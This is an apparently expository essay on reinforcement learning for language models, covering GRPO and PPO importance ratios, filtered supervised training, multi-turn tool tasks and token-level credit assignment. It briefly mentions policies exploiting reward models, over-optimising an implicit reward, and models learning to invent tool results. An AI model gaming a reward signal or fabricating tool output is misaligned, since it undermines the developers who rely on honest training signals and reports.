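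Leaving out the later penalties does change the average gradient. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) examines this in distillation, where one model learns to match another's probabilities. The usual algorithm penalizes each token only for its own divergence, although an unusual token can lead to text where the two models disagree strongly. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero, and it gives a biased estimate of the true gradient. GRPO usually adds its KL penalty to the loss token by token, so it also ignores each token's effect on later divergence.

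Baselines can also vary within a response. In Lambert's illustration of PPO, a response earns a reward of 0.73, and the value network predicts 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73 at successive tokens. Each token's weight is the reward minus the prediction, so the weights fall from 0.28 at the first token to 0 at the last. With a single baseline of 0.45, every token would get a weight of 0.28. Each prediction depends only on the text before the token, so the average update is again the same.

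Standard GRPO divides each response's update by its length. If two responses have an advantage of 1 and contain 4 and 7 tokens, each token gets a weight of 0.25 in the first and 0.14 in the second. This division doesn't follow from treating a response as one action or as a sequence of actions, because the gradient is a plain sum over tokens either way. Lambert lists two alternatives that weight all tokens equally: dividing by the number of tokens in the batch or by a fixed maximum length.

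### Correcting for an older policy

The choice matters most when the policy has changed since it generated the samples. PPO's ratio of new to old probability, a form of importance sampling, is one of several ways to correct for this change. If a response has two tokens whose probabilities have risen by factors of 1.2 and 1.1, the ratio is 1.32 when the whole response is one action, while each token keeps its own ratio when the response is a sequence of actions.

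| Ratio | Weight on first token | Weight on second token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Each token separately (PPO, GRPO) | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Geometric mean of the token ratios (GSPO) | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Product up to this token (CTPO) | 1.20 | 1.32 |

The ratio for the whole response gives the right gradient on average, but it is too noisy for long text. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the ratio is about 21,000, and a few such samples can dominate a batch.

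Token ratios stay close to 1 but correct only part of the change in policy. Han and Hu explain that each ratio adjusts for the choice of the next token, while the text before that token still comes from the old policy. The result is the gradient of a substitute objective, which approximates the real one near the old policy. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, derive a similar result by replacing the product of the ratios with 1 plus the sum of each ratio's difference from 1. In the example, this gives 1.30 instead of 1.32. The approximation gets worse as the policies become more different.

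Many of the same researchers, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had criticized token ratios more harshly a few months earlier. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call GRPO's objective ill-posed because the reward is for the whole response while the correction applies to single tokens. Their method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of a response's token ratios and clips whole responses instead of tokens. Its clipping range runs from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above it, far narrower than GRPO's 0.2 below and 0.27 above.

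In the GSPO paper's experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned more from the same amount of computation. The model was a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. After one update, about 10% of the experts it used for a given response had changed, which made the token ratios swing widely. GRPO needed an extra procedure that reused the old choice of experts, but GSPO trained stably without it.

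The experiment supports GSPO for such models, but "ill-posed" is too strong. When the policy hasn't changed since sampling, every ratio is 1, and GSPO and GRPO have the same gradient. GSPO's geometric mean isn't the correct importance weight either. In the later experiments, which used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, a basic policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method when the samples were fresh. With older samples, clipping and the reuse of experts became essential.

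Averaging can also hide a serious error in one token. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model may compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces training collapses to responses in which only a few tokens, or even one, had badly mismatched probabilities. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in one program and 0.01 in the other. In a 1,000-token response whose other ratios are 1, that token would lower the geometric mean only to 0.996. If the response had a positive advantage, GSPO wouldn't clip it. The LongCat team instead filters out mismatches token by token.

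Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, propose the product in the table's last row. They prove that it gives an unbiased gradient with a less noisy ratio than the whole-response ratio. The proof assumes that the trainer knows the true advantage of each token. It doesn't cover CTPO, the algorithm they tested, because CTPO gives every token the same advantage, calculated from a final reward that also depends on later tokens chosen by the old policy. *HISPO* (2026) tries another compromise, with ratios for segments of a response.

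Clipping the ratios also makes the reward's arbitrary zero point matter again. Suppose the old policy wrote A and B equally often and the new one writes A 70% of the time. The ratios are 1.4 and 0.6, and adding 1 to both rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged. If the trainer clips the ratios to 1.2 and 0.8, the same addition shifts the average gradient on A's logit by −0.10. Han and Hu show how to remove this effect by subtracting the average of the weighted gradients.

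### GRPO as training on filtered samples

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that the MDP description is so degenerate that training under it amounts to a form of supervised learning. They study GRPO on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 or 0. They object to the assumptions that the state contains only the prompt and the model's past actions, and that the trainer spreads the final reward evenly over the tokens, regardless of which ones helped.

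They simplify GRPO's objective in four steps:

1. Drop the KL penalty.
2. Assume that every ratio lies inside the clipping range, so that clipping does nothing.
3. Move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since all tokens in a response share it.
4. Separate the right responses from the wrong ones.

The remaining update makes the tokens of correct responses more probable and those of incorrect responses less probable. They call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. It repeats the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning described earlier, with a program checking the answers.

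The two methods still weight responses differently. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, GRPO gives a right response a weight of +2 and a wrong one −0.5. The filtered method in the experiments always used +0.5 and −0.5. Both methods skip problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

The team compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

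| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.7 | 0.1 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Filtered, right answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Filtered, wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Filtered, both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

On GSM8K, GRPO and filtered training on both kinds of answer score within two points of each other. This also held for larger models. Qwen3-8B rose from 65.3% to 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with filtered training. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 82.4% with GRPO, 81.9% with PPO and 83.7% with filtered training.

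However, GSM8K isn't a demanding comparison, because methods can easily tie when training mainly brings out an ability the model already has. The smaller Qwen model went from almost nothing to 55.3% by learning only from its mistakes, so it could probably already solve many of the problems and was failing partly because of how it presented its answers. The DeepSeek model's score of only 0.07% before this training also suggests a format problem, since its developers had already tuned it for mathematics.

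Elsewhere the results differ more than the paper's summary suggests. On Countdown, with the larger Qwen model, GRPO beats the filtered method by 5.5 points and training on right answers alone by 18. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems not used in training, GRPO lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 40.8% to 34.0%, while the filtered method raised it to 49.4%. Samineni and colleagues call the filtered method's advantage "slightly higher performance". The tables give no error ranges, so some of these gaps may be due to chance in a single run.

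### Does the reduction hold?

Dropping the KL penalty seems reasonable on these tasks. In the table, removing it from GRPO changed accuracy by −1.4 to +4.7 points. Lambert reports that many developers who train on checkable answers switch it off. RLHF depends on it much more, as the "pls halp" summaries show.

The assumption about clipping is guaranteed to hold only for the first update on each batch. Samineni and colleagues describe the filtered method as also including importance ratios and clipping, so the experiments don't show that clipping is unnecessary.

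The filtered method differs from supervised fine-tuning mainly in keeping the wrong answers, since supervised fine-tuning only makes its examples more probable. The filtered method weights right answers by +0.5 and wrong ones by −0.5, as REINFORCE does with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of 0.5. It is therefore a policy gradient with a cruder baseline than GRPO's, and the same algebra would equally justify calling it reinforcement learning. In the experiments, the cruder baseline is often good enough.

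Training only on correct answers is closer to what people usually call supervised learning. It did worse than GRPO in three of the four Qwen comparisons and better in the other. But Samineni and colleagues attribute the value of the training to sampling answers from the current model and filtering them, and their results are not evidence that a fixed set of human answers would do as well.

### Why the responses get longer

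DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes long chains of thought, produced increasingly long responses during training, and its developers saw this as a sign of better reasoning. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in length to the way GRPO divides a response's advantage among its tokens. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 when the response has 100 tokens and −0.0025 when it has 400. The model can therefore reduce the penalty on each token of a wrong response by writing more. When the response is right, each token gets a larger positive weight if the response is shorter.

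In tests on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, right answers became slightly longer under GRPO, while wrong answers first shortened and then grew substantially. The filtered method showed the same pattern when it included wrong answers. Without them, answer lengths stayed roughly constant.

This is decent evidence that wrong answers drive the growth, but it doesn't show that the MDP description is at fault. The incentive comes from dividing by length, which a trainer can stop doing while keeping both structural assumptions. The problems a model still gets wrong late in training are also likely to be harder, and the model may write longer attempts at those anyway. And a result from one small model that could write at most 1,024 tokens is weak evidence of why R1 came to write many thousands.

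### Karpathy's objection and checkable rewards

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, considered RLHF barely reinforcement learning for a different reason. In remarks from August 2024 that Willison (2024) quotes, he called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it measures what human raters tend to like rather than whether the model has solved the problem. A policy soon learns to exploit it, so training can't run for long. He thought nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain and at scale, because nobody knew how to give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python.

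Karpathy's complaint is about the quality of the reward, and would apply equally to a task with a thousand steps. Training on checkable answers has since addressed much of it. By Lambert's account, R1's developers started with over 100,000 filtered reasoning samples, then used reinforcement learning on checkable problems until the results stopped improving. They next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. One of Karpathy's examples, translating code, now looks fairly checkable, since a program can run tests on the result. For general requests, R1's last stage still relied on reward models trained on preferences.

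In R1's main training, the model writes one long response, and a checker scores it at the end. This training has the objective reward that Karpathy wanted and the structure that Samineni and colleagues call reinforcement learning in name only.

Researchers conventionally count problems with one action per episode as reinforcement learning. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces an algorithm for training language models, refers to "the contextual bandit formulation" of reinforcement learning and treats the whole response as one choice. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a bandit is a special case of an MDP, and that its main advantage here is that the learner doesn't need to explore how the environment behaves. It still has to explore which responses score well. So the bandit structure alone doesn't disqualify RLHF as reinforcement learning, though much of the theory about planning and delayed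 consequences doesn't apply.

### When somebody else writes part of the text

The task changes when the model receives text it didn't write and couldn't have predicted, such as a user's answer to a question or a result from a tool like a search engine or Python interpreter. The model then needs a rule for what to write after each possible reply, because no single text written in advance would suit all of them.

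Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. An immediate answer is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. If the model first asks which meaning the user intended, it can be right every time, for a reward of 0.9 after a discount of γ = 0.9 for the extra turn. A reward model that scores only the next reply may well score the immediate answer higher, because the clarifying question doesn't answer the request. To reward asking, the trainer has to let the conversation continue and pass some of the later reward back to the question. Lambert expects discounting to become relevant again for agents, models that take several actions such as running code or browsing the web.

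The exact solution for the best policy also fails when applied to whole episodes. Suppose a model can either answer directly, for a reward of 0.6, or call a tool whose result is worth 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The reference model calls the tool half the time, and β is 0.1.

| Episode | Reference probability | Reward | Probability from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call, good result | 0.25 | 1 | 0.965 |
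| Tool call, bad result | 0.25 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| Direct answer | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.035 |

The formula makes a good result almost certain, but the model controls only whether to call the tool. If it called the tool 96% of the time, its average reward would be about 0.50. The best policy comes from first averaging over the tool's results, which gives the call an expected reward of 0.5, and then applying the formula to the choice between rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. That policy calls the tool 27% of the time and has an average reward of 0.57. When the model writes all the text itself, there are no outside results to average over, so reweighting whole responses is correct.

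Training on such tasks also requires an environment that can react to whatever the current policy writes, because a recorded conversation contains the user's replies to messages that policy didn't write. The update and any importance ratios must leave out the tokens that came from the user or the tool. The policy didn't generate those tokens, and making them more probable could teach the model to invent tool results.

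Baselines also need more care, because some of the variation in reward now comes from luck. Suppose two search results are equally likely, and one gives the model a 90% chance of success while the other gives it 30%. The average is 60%. A failure after the bad result gets an advantage of −0.6 against that average, but only −0.3 against an estimate made after the result arrived. Both baselines give the correct gradient on average, but the second keeps the luck of the search out of the advantage assigned to the model's later words.

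Zhou, Du and Li (2024), in *Reflect-RL*, class RLHF as a bandit problem and their own tasks as MDPs. In one of these tasks, a language model explores a file system with commands such as listing a folder or opening a file. A second model, which doesn't change during reinforcement learning, comments on the situation before each action. The main model first learns from GPT-4's examples, including recoveries from deliberate mistakes. Because successful episodes were too rare for ordinary training, the team also gave extra rewards or arranged the tasks in a helpful order. With this method, a version of GPT-2 with 1.56 billion parameters did better than larger open models such as Mistral 7B, and better than either supervised training or reinforcement learning without the comments.

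More recent agent training often keeps the simpler methods. Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested CTPO on mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters that could write and run Python code over up to five turns. CTPO had better average results than GRPO and GSPO at both sizes. All three methods used one reward for the final answer and gave every token the same advantage. This is valid because the plain policy gradient is correct for any MDP, but it gives the model no direct signal about which turn went wrong. The paper's formal description adds only the model's own tokens to the state, although in the experiment the state also includes the interpreter's output.

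Other designs treat turns separately. Zheng, Liu and colleagues offer a variant of GSPO for multi-turn training that keeps one ratio for the whole response but allows a different advantage for each token. *Workflow-R1* (2026) optimises sub-sequences for multi-turn workflows.

### A test for telling the cases apart

We can classify a task by how much reward the best policy would lose if it had to write all its text before receiving any reply. If the policy would lose nothing, the response is effectively one action, however long it is. In the ambiguous request example, the policy would lose 0.4 because it would have to guess what the user meant.

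| Task | What arrives before the model finishes | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Write a summary for a reward model to score | Nothing | One action |
| Reason for 30,000 tokens, then give an answer for checking | Nothing | One action |
| Write a program for a grader to test afterwards | Nothing | One action |
| Write the next reply in a recorded conversation | Nothing | One action |
| Write a program, run it and correct it | The program's output or errors | Sequence |
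| Hold a whole conversation with a user | The user's replies | Sequence |

The test doesn't require randomness, because a fixed result can still be unknown to the model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) studies problems in which each action has a fixed result that the learner may not know, and notes that these include the token-level MDP. A file's contents may stay the same, for example, but a model that hasn't opened the file can't plan around them. The answer can therefore depend on the model as well as the task. A capable model can predict that a calculator will return 56 for 7 × 8, but it probably needs the calculator to find the product of two 40-digit numbers, even though that result is just as fixed.

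## Giving credit to individual tokens

In standard RLHF, one bad word can lower the score of a whole response, and training then makes every token in that response less probable. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize*, asked why Stiennon and colleagues had accepted this in their summarisation work. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a reader can see that the fault is "Canada". OpenAI's pipeline loses that information because it records only which of two texts is better, and reinforcement learning then needs many scores to identify the tokens at fault.

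### Marking the wrong words

nostalgebraist suggested that people mark individual tokens as good or bad. Training would then raise the probability of the good tokens and lower that of the bad ones, which is close to ordinary language-model training. He pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already wrote well after next-token training alone, so good writing doesn't generally require a reward for the whole text.

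OpenAI's paper gave several reasons for going beyond imitation. The usual loss doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from a different synonym, some human demonstrations are poor, and a model's own text can drift from its training text. nostalgebraist thought none of these problems required scoring the whole text. Token labels would separate made-up facts from harmless synonyms, any method that trains on the model's own samples can address drift, and poor data is a problem for OpenAI's method too.

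A commenter thought the proposal amounted to OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1. The horizon is the number of steps over which a token can receive credit for later rewards. nostalgebraist replied that shortening the horizon alone would break OpenAI's method, because its only reward comes at the end. Suppose the response is "Capital of Canada" followed by an end token, and the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. With a horizon of 1, only the end token gets a penalty, and the policy still generates everything before it as the original model did. If a person marks "Canada" instead, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and 0, and the penalty applies to the right word. The commenter agreed.

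The proposal works best for faults that a reader can recognise from the preceding text, but many faults can't be recognised that way. If a summary omits the main point, no individual word is wrong, although a labeller could perhaps mark the end token as premature. A condescending tone may come from twenty words that are each harmless. If an essay promises three reasons and gives two, the mistake may be the word "three", but nobody can tell until the end, and with a horizon of 1 a penalty given there wouldn't count against that word. A labeller who compares two whole texts can take all of these faults into account.

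Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* that token labels are also expensive and that people often disagree about them. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) credits Zeqiu Wu and colleagues with an early demonstration, in 2023, that RLHF works better when people mark individual passages as irrelevant or incorrect. But he thinks such labelling can't scale to the amount of data developers now use. The labels also cover only text that people have read, so a developer would still need a second model to predict labels for the policy's new samples.

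### Credit from expected reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused a result. The standard tool is a value function, which gives the expected final reward if the current policy finishes a partial response. A token's credit is the value after it minus the value before it.

Suppose the prompt is "What is Paris?", a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets −1, and the policy answers correctly 75% of the time. Before the policy writes anything, the expected reward is 0.5.

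| Token | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| of | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Canada | 0.6 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| End token | −0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |

After "Canada", the policy still has a 10% chance of correcting itself, and the end token removes that chance. The credits add up to −1.5, the final reward minus the expected reward at the start, because the values in between cancel. A method that treats the response as one action gives every token −1.5, including "of", which slightly raised the expected reward.

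Whole-response credit still gives the right update on average. Among responses that begin "Capital of", the token "of" gets a weight of +0.5 in the 80% that end correctly and −1.5 in the other 20%. The average is +0.1, the same as the token's own credit. But the weights have a standard deviation of 0.8, so the trainer would need about 64 such samples to bring the typical error down to 0.1. Exact values would give +0.1 from a single sample, so finer credit reduces the number of samples needed without changing what the policy is learning to do.

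In practice, nobody has exact values. According to the notes *llm rl variance*, good rewards for each token would greatly reduce the noise, but the ones people can write down for language models are often misspecified. If a value network still predicts 0.6 after the mistaken token "Canada", that token gets no blame and the end token gets −1.6. More samples reduce noise but don't correct this kind of error.

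### Reading credit from a DPO model

A model trained with DPO already provides a number for each token, because its implicit reward for a response is a sum of one log-ratio term per token. *From r to Q* shows why these terms can serve as credit. If the policy is the exact best one, q, and the only reward comes at the end, then for every token

β log(q(token | text so far) / π₀(token | text so far)) = V(after) − V(before)

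V is again the expected final reward, but under the best policy instead of the current one, and with the KL penalty subtracted. After the end token, V is the reward. Before that, it is β times the log of the average of exp(reward/β) over completions sampled from the reference model. At the prompt, this equals the β log Z in the exact solution.

The next table applies the formula to "Capital of Canada", assuming the reference model has the same chances of finishing correctly as the policy above.

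| Token | Credit under the current policy | Log-ratio term, β = 1 | Log-ratio term, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| of | +0.1 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Canada | −1.4 | −1.32 | −0.21 |
| End token | −0.2 | −0.49 | −1.77 |

At β = 1, "Canada" gets most of the blame. At β = 0.1, the end token does, because the best policy would almost always go on to correct the mistake, so most of the harm comes from stopping without a correction. A person asked to mark the faulty word would still mark "Canada".

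A real DPO model only approximates q. Its training data compare whole responses, so they constrain the sum of the terms but not how that sum is divided among tokens. *From r to Q* acknowledges that how closely the learned credit matches the true credit depends on the training data.

The paper's evidence is a few examples. In one, a Reddit user asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary to mention an offer of $250,000 and a management position. The log-ratios of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model changed substantially at both errors and little on the other words. In another test, they used beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable. Keeping five partial responses improved the DPO model's win rate by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more made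 the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which looks like over-optimisation of the implicit reward.

*DPO Meets PPO* uses the log-ratios as rewards in PPO. Its method, Reinforced Token Optimization, first trains a DPO model and freezes it. During PPO, the reward for each token is its log-ratio under the frozen model minus the usual KL penalty, and the reward for the end token also includes the score of a small reward model. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, and Arena-Hard, with a correction for style.

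| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| Log-ratio rewards, all moved to the end token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Log-ratio rewards, moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Log-ratio rewards, on each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| As above, but with the same total as the small reward model's score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The middle three rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in where the rewards fall. Spreading the rewards over the tokens adds 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard.

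For the last row, the researchers subtracted the sum of the log-ratios from the end token's reward, so each response's total was simply the reward model's score. This is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 leaves the best policy unchanged. The added terms from any token onwards sum to a number that depends only on the earlier text, so they act as a baseline in the plain policy gradient. The result stayed about as good after the subtraction, so the log-ratios helped mainly by improving the timing of the rewards and contributed little as a judgement of the whole response.

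The paper also gives a theoretical argument. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a learner that sees only whole-response scores may have to try all Aᴴ responses to find the best one. With token rewards, the number falls to about A^(ξ+1), where ξ is small if a strong model gives the best response a fairly high probability. With two possible tokens, responses three tokens long and ξ = 1, that is four responses instead of eight. But the token rewards in this proof are the strong model's own log-probabilities, so the method requires a model that already favours the right answer. The proof also assumes that the learner starts with no idea which responses are likely to be good, unlike a pretrained policy.

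### Attention weights and hidden words

A reward model's attention weights may indicate which tokens mattered. In a transformer, the network behind nearly all language models, each position combines information from earlier positions in a weighted average, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the weights from the reward model's last layer at the position where it computes the score, rescale them to sum to 1 over the response, and divide the score among the tokens in those proportions. The method needs almost no extra computation, since the reward model calculates the weights anyway.

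If the weights on the four tokens of "Capital of Canada" were 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, a score of −1 would be split into −0.1, −0.1, −0.7 and −0.1. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the score. Good words in a bad response therefore still get a penalty, though a smaller one.

Chan and colleagues prove that the method keeps the same best policy. This is plausible because each response's shares add up to its original score (or a fixed multiple of it, depending on the version). But the proof uses the same final score before and after each token, although the choice of token can change that score. This matters for PPO, which gives a token credit only for rewards from that position onwards. If nearly all the attention fell on the first token, nearly all the reward would arrive there, and later tokens would get almost no credit even if they had determined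 the score. So keeping the same best policy doesn't ensure that PPO moves towards it.

*SCAR* (2025) objects that attention weights are only a rough proxy for importance. It instead uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a payoff among players according to what each contributes. The players are segments of the response.

Koo and colleagues compared attention with SHAP and LIME, two general methods for explaining a network's output. Both methods hide different sets of tokens from the reward model, measure how the score changes, and fit a linear model to estimate each token's contribution. They also tuned mixtures of these signals with the final score, using an automated search over 25 short training runs. The table gives percentage win rates against the supervised starting model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

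| Source of token rewards | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None, score at the end | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 51.4 | 61.4 |
| SHAP | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| LIME | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| LIME, tuned | 57.6 | 56.7 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 56.3 | 64.8 |

On HH-RLHF, all nine of the paper's token-level variants beat the single score at the end, but ordinary RLHF was a weak baseline because it did no better than the starting model. On UltraFeedback, four of the nine did worse than the single score, including the best one on HH-RLHF. The tuned versions could also train on the data twice. Attention is a more modest option that gained 2.7 and 3.8 points without tuning.

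### A reward model that scores unfinished responses

Nikulkov changes the training so that the reward model's output at every token, and not only at the end token, predicts the final score. The reward model would then be a value function as well. He adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss:

- the squared difference between the output at each token and the final score
- the squared difference between the outputs at neighbouring tokens.

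In each case only the earlier output moves towards the later one. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalties by making its final scores less accurate.

Squared error works because the average score minimises it. If four out of five responses that begin "Capital of" score 1 and the fifth scores −1, the best guess after "of" is 0.6. The two penalties correspond to the usual ways of training a value network, which learns either from the final reward or from its own next prediction.

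Nikulkov trained the models on about 72,000 preference pairs and tested whether they could pick the preferred response when given both responses in full or only the first half of each.

| Starting model | Training | Accuracy, whole response (%) | Accuracy, first half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Standard | 86.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | DPO log-ratios | 79.8 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | With both penalties | 86.5 | 57.6 |
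| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 92.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO log-ratios | 84.4 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With both penalties | 92.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | Standard | 93.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | DPO log-ratios | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | With both penalties | 93.6 | 88.9 |

For the two larger models, the penalties make half a response nearly as informative as the whole one, with almost no loss of final accuracy. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gains much less. DPO log-ratios do better than that model on half-responses, but they are less accurate on complete responses at every model size.

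A response's style may reveal its quality from the start, so a method can predict the winner early without locating a fault. ProcessBench tests location more directly, because the task is to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. Nikulkov's method, using only labels for whether final answers were correct, scored 44.9 out of 100 with Llama 3.1 8B. DPO log-ratios scored 43.2 and attention weights 24.7. A 72-billion-parameter model that learned from labels on each step scored 78.3. Part of that lead must come from the model's size, but the lead suggests that labels on final answers leave much of the credit problem unsolved.

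In one example, the model had to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 instead of 8. The new reward model's output fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as later numbers were correct, while the standard model's output fluctuated throughout. A developer could plot a reward model's output in this way to find out which parts of a response lower it.

Nikulkov then used the new reward model in PPO as the reward model and the value network. When its weights were frozen, this setup cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the policy's scores stayed about the same. In another version, he trained a small set of added weights for the value predictions. The more accurate values didn't produce better responses. A language-model judge preferred the resulting policy's responses in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO policy's in 34.3%, and the rest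 were ties or depended on which response was shown first.

These values also predict how the writers of the training data would have finished a response, whereas credit during training depends on how the current policy would finish it. Nikulkov found that the frozen model worked in practice despite this mismatch, but that its outputs only approximated the expected final score.

### The case for one weight per response

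In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF doesn't need value estimates for partial responses. They trained Llama and Pythia models on Anthropic's chat comparisons and on Reddit summaries. REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. RLOO, which applies one weight to the whole response, beat PPO, DPO and fine-tuning on the best of several samples. Dropping the value network also removes one of the four models that PPO usually keeps in memory.

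These comparisons change several things at once, but another experiment isolates the use of values. PPO's λ setting, between 0 and 1, controls how much it relies on the value network. A token's weight is its own credit, plus λ times the next token's credit, plus λ² times the credit of the one after that, and so on. The weights for "Capital of Canada" are as follows.

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Whole response as one action |
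|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0 | −0.33 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| of | +0.1 | −0.65 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Canada | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| End token | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.5 |

At λ = 0, each token gets only its own credit, which is ideal if the values are exact. At λ = 1, the later values cancel, and each token's weight is the final reward minus the value before that token. With λ = 1, errors in the value network add noise but no bias.

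Ahmadian and colleagues trained a Llama 7B model with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell with each reduction and was lowest at 0, the setting that should locate faults most precisely. They explain that RLHF starts from a strong model, which puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. This makes the updates much less noisy than in training from scratch, so the bias added by reducing the noise further outweighs the benefit. Earlier reports that REINFORCE fails on text came mostly from experiments on models with weak starting points.

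The experiment tests a value network that is still learning, so it doesn't show that accurate token credit would be useless. In Nikulkov's experiments, an ordinary value network took 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. His own value model was accurate from the start, but it didn't produce a better final policy. Together, the two results suggest that poor values can do real harm in ordinary RLHF and that good ones do little to improve quality.

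### When finer credit has paid

The gains in *DPO Meets PPO* seem to contradict this, since the same rewards worked much better when they were spread over the tokens. PPO may partly explain the difference. At λ = 0.95, a reward at the end reaches a token 100 positions earlier with only 0.6% of its strength, and the value network has to supply the rest. Rewards on nearby tokens reduce the dependence on that network, but setting λ to 1 or using RLOO also does this, and more simply. *DPO Meets PPO* compares its method with PPO and several relatives of DPO, but not with RLOO. Koo and colleagues also used PPO for all their reinforcement learning. These results support adding token rewards to PPO, but they don't show whether the same rewards would improve a method that already worked well with one weight per response.

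*DPO Meets PPO* also reports that training needed less data. With token rewards, the policy matched PPO's final performance using about an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO had levelled off. This result is expected if finer credit mainly reduces noise. Needing less data should matter most when each sample takes a lot of time or money to collect, for example because a person has to judge it or an agent needs an hour to complete the task.

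*Training LLMs using RL* (2025) attributes models' expert-level results on mathematics and coding benchmarks to training with a single score at the end of each response. DeepSeek trained R1 this way. Long chains of thought should make whole-response credit harder to learn from, because a few decisive steps may get the same weight as thousands of routine tokens. But programs can check mathematics and coding answers with little compute, so developers can reduce the resulting noise by drawing more samples instead of locating each mistake. The success of these models shows that one weight per response is enough to learn long reasoning, though it may not be the most efficient way.

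## Training on preferences without reinforcement learning

A developer can skip reinforcement learning and fit the policy directly to human comparisons of responses, as DPO does. The two main arguments for doing so are that maximising a reward is the wrong goal for a language model, and that the policy can't learn anything from its own samples that wasn't already in the comparisons, because people made all their judgements before training began.

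### Matching a target instead of maximising a reward

Korbak and colleagues start from the policy with the highest average reward, which in the earlier example with three responses always writes C. They call this distribution collapse. More exploration wouldn't prevent it, because a policy that had tried every response equally often would still settle on C. They list earlier studies in which models trained on a reward lost fluency and variety in tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code.

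Someone who asks for a summary may only want the best one. Korbak and colleagues accept this, but point out that a full distribution over responses also shows how uncertain the model is. Software can use the variety too, for example by sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer.

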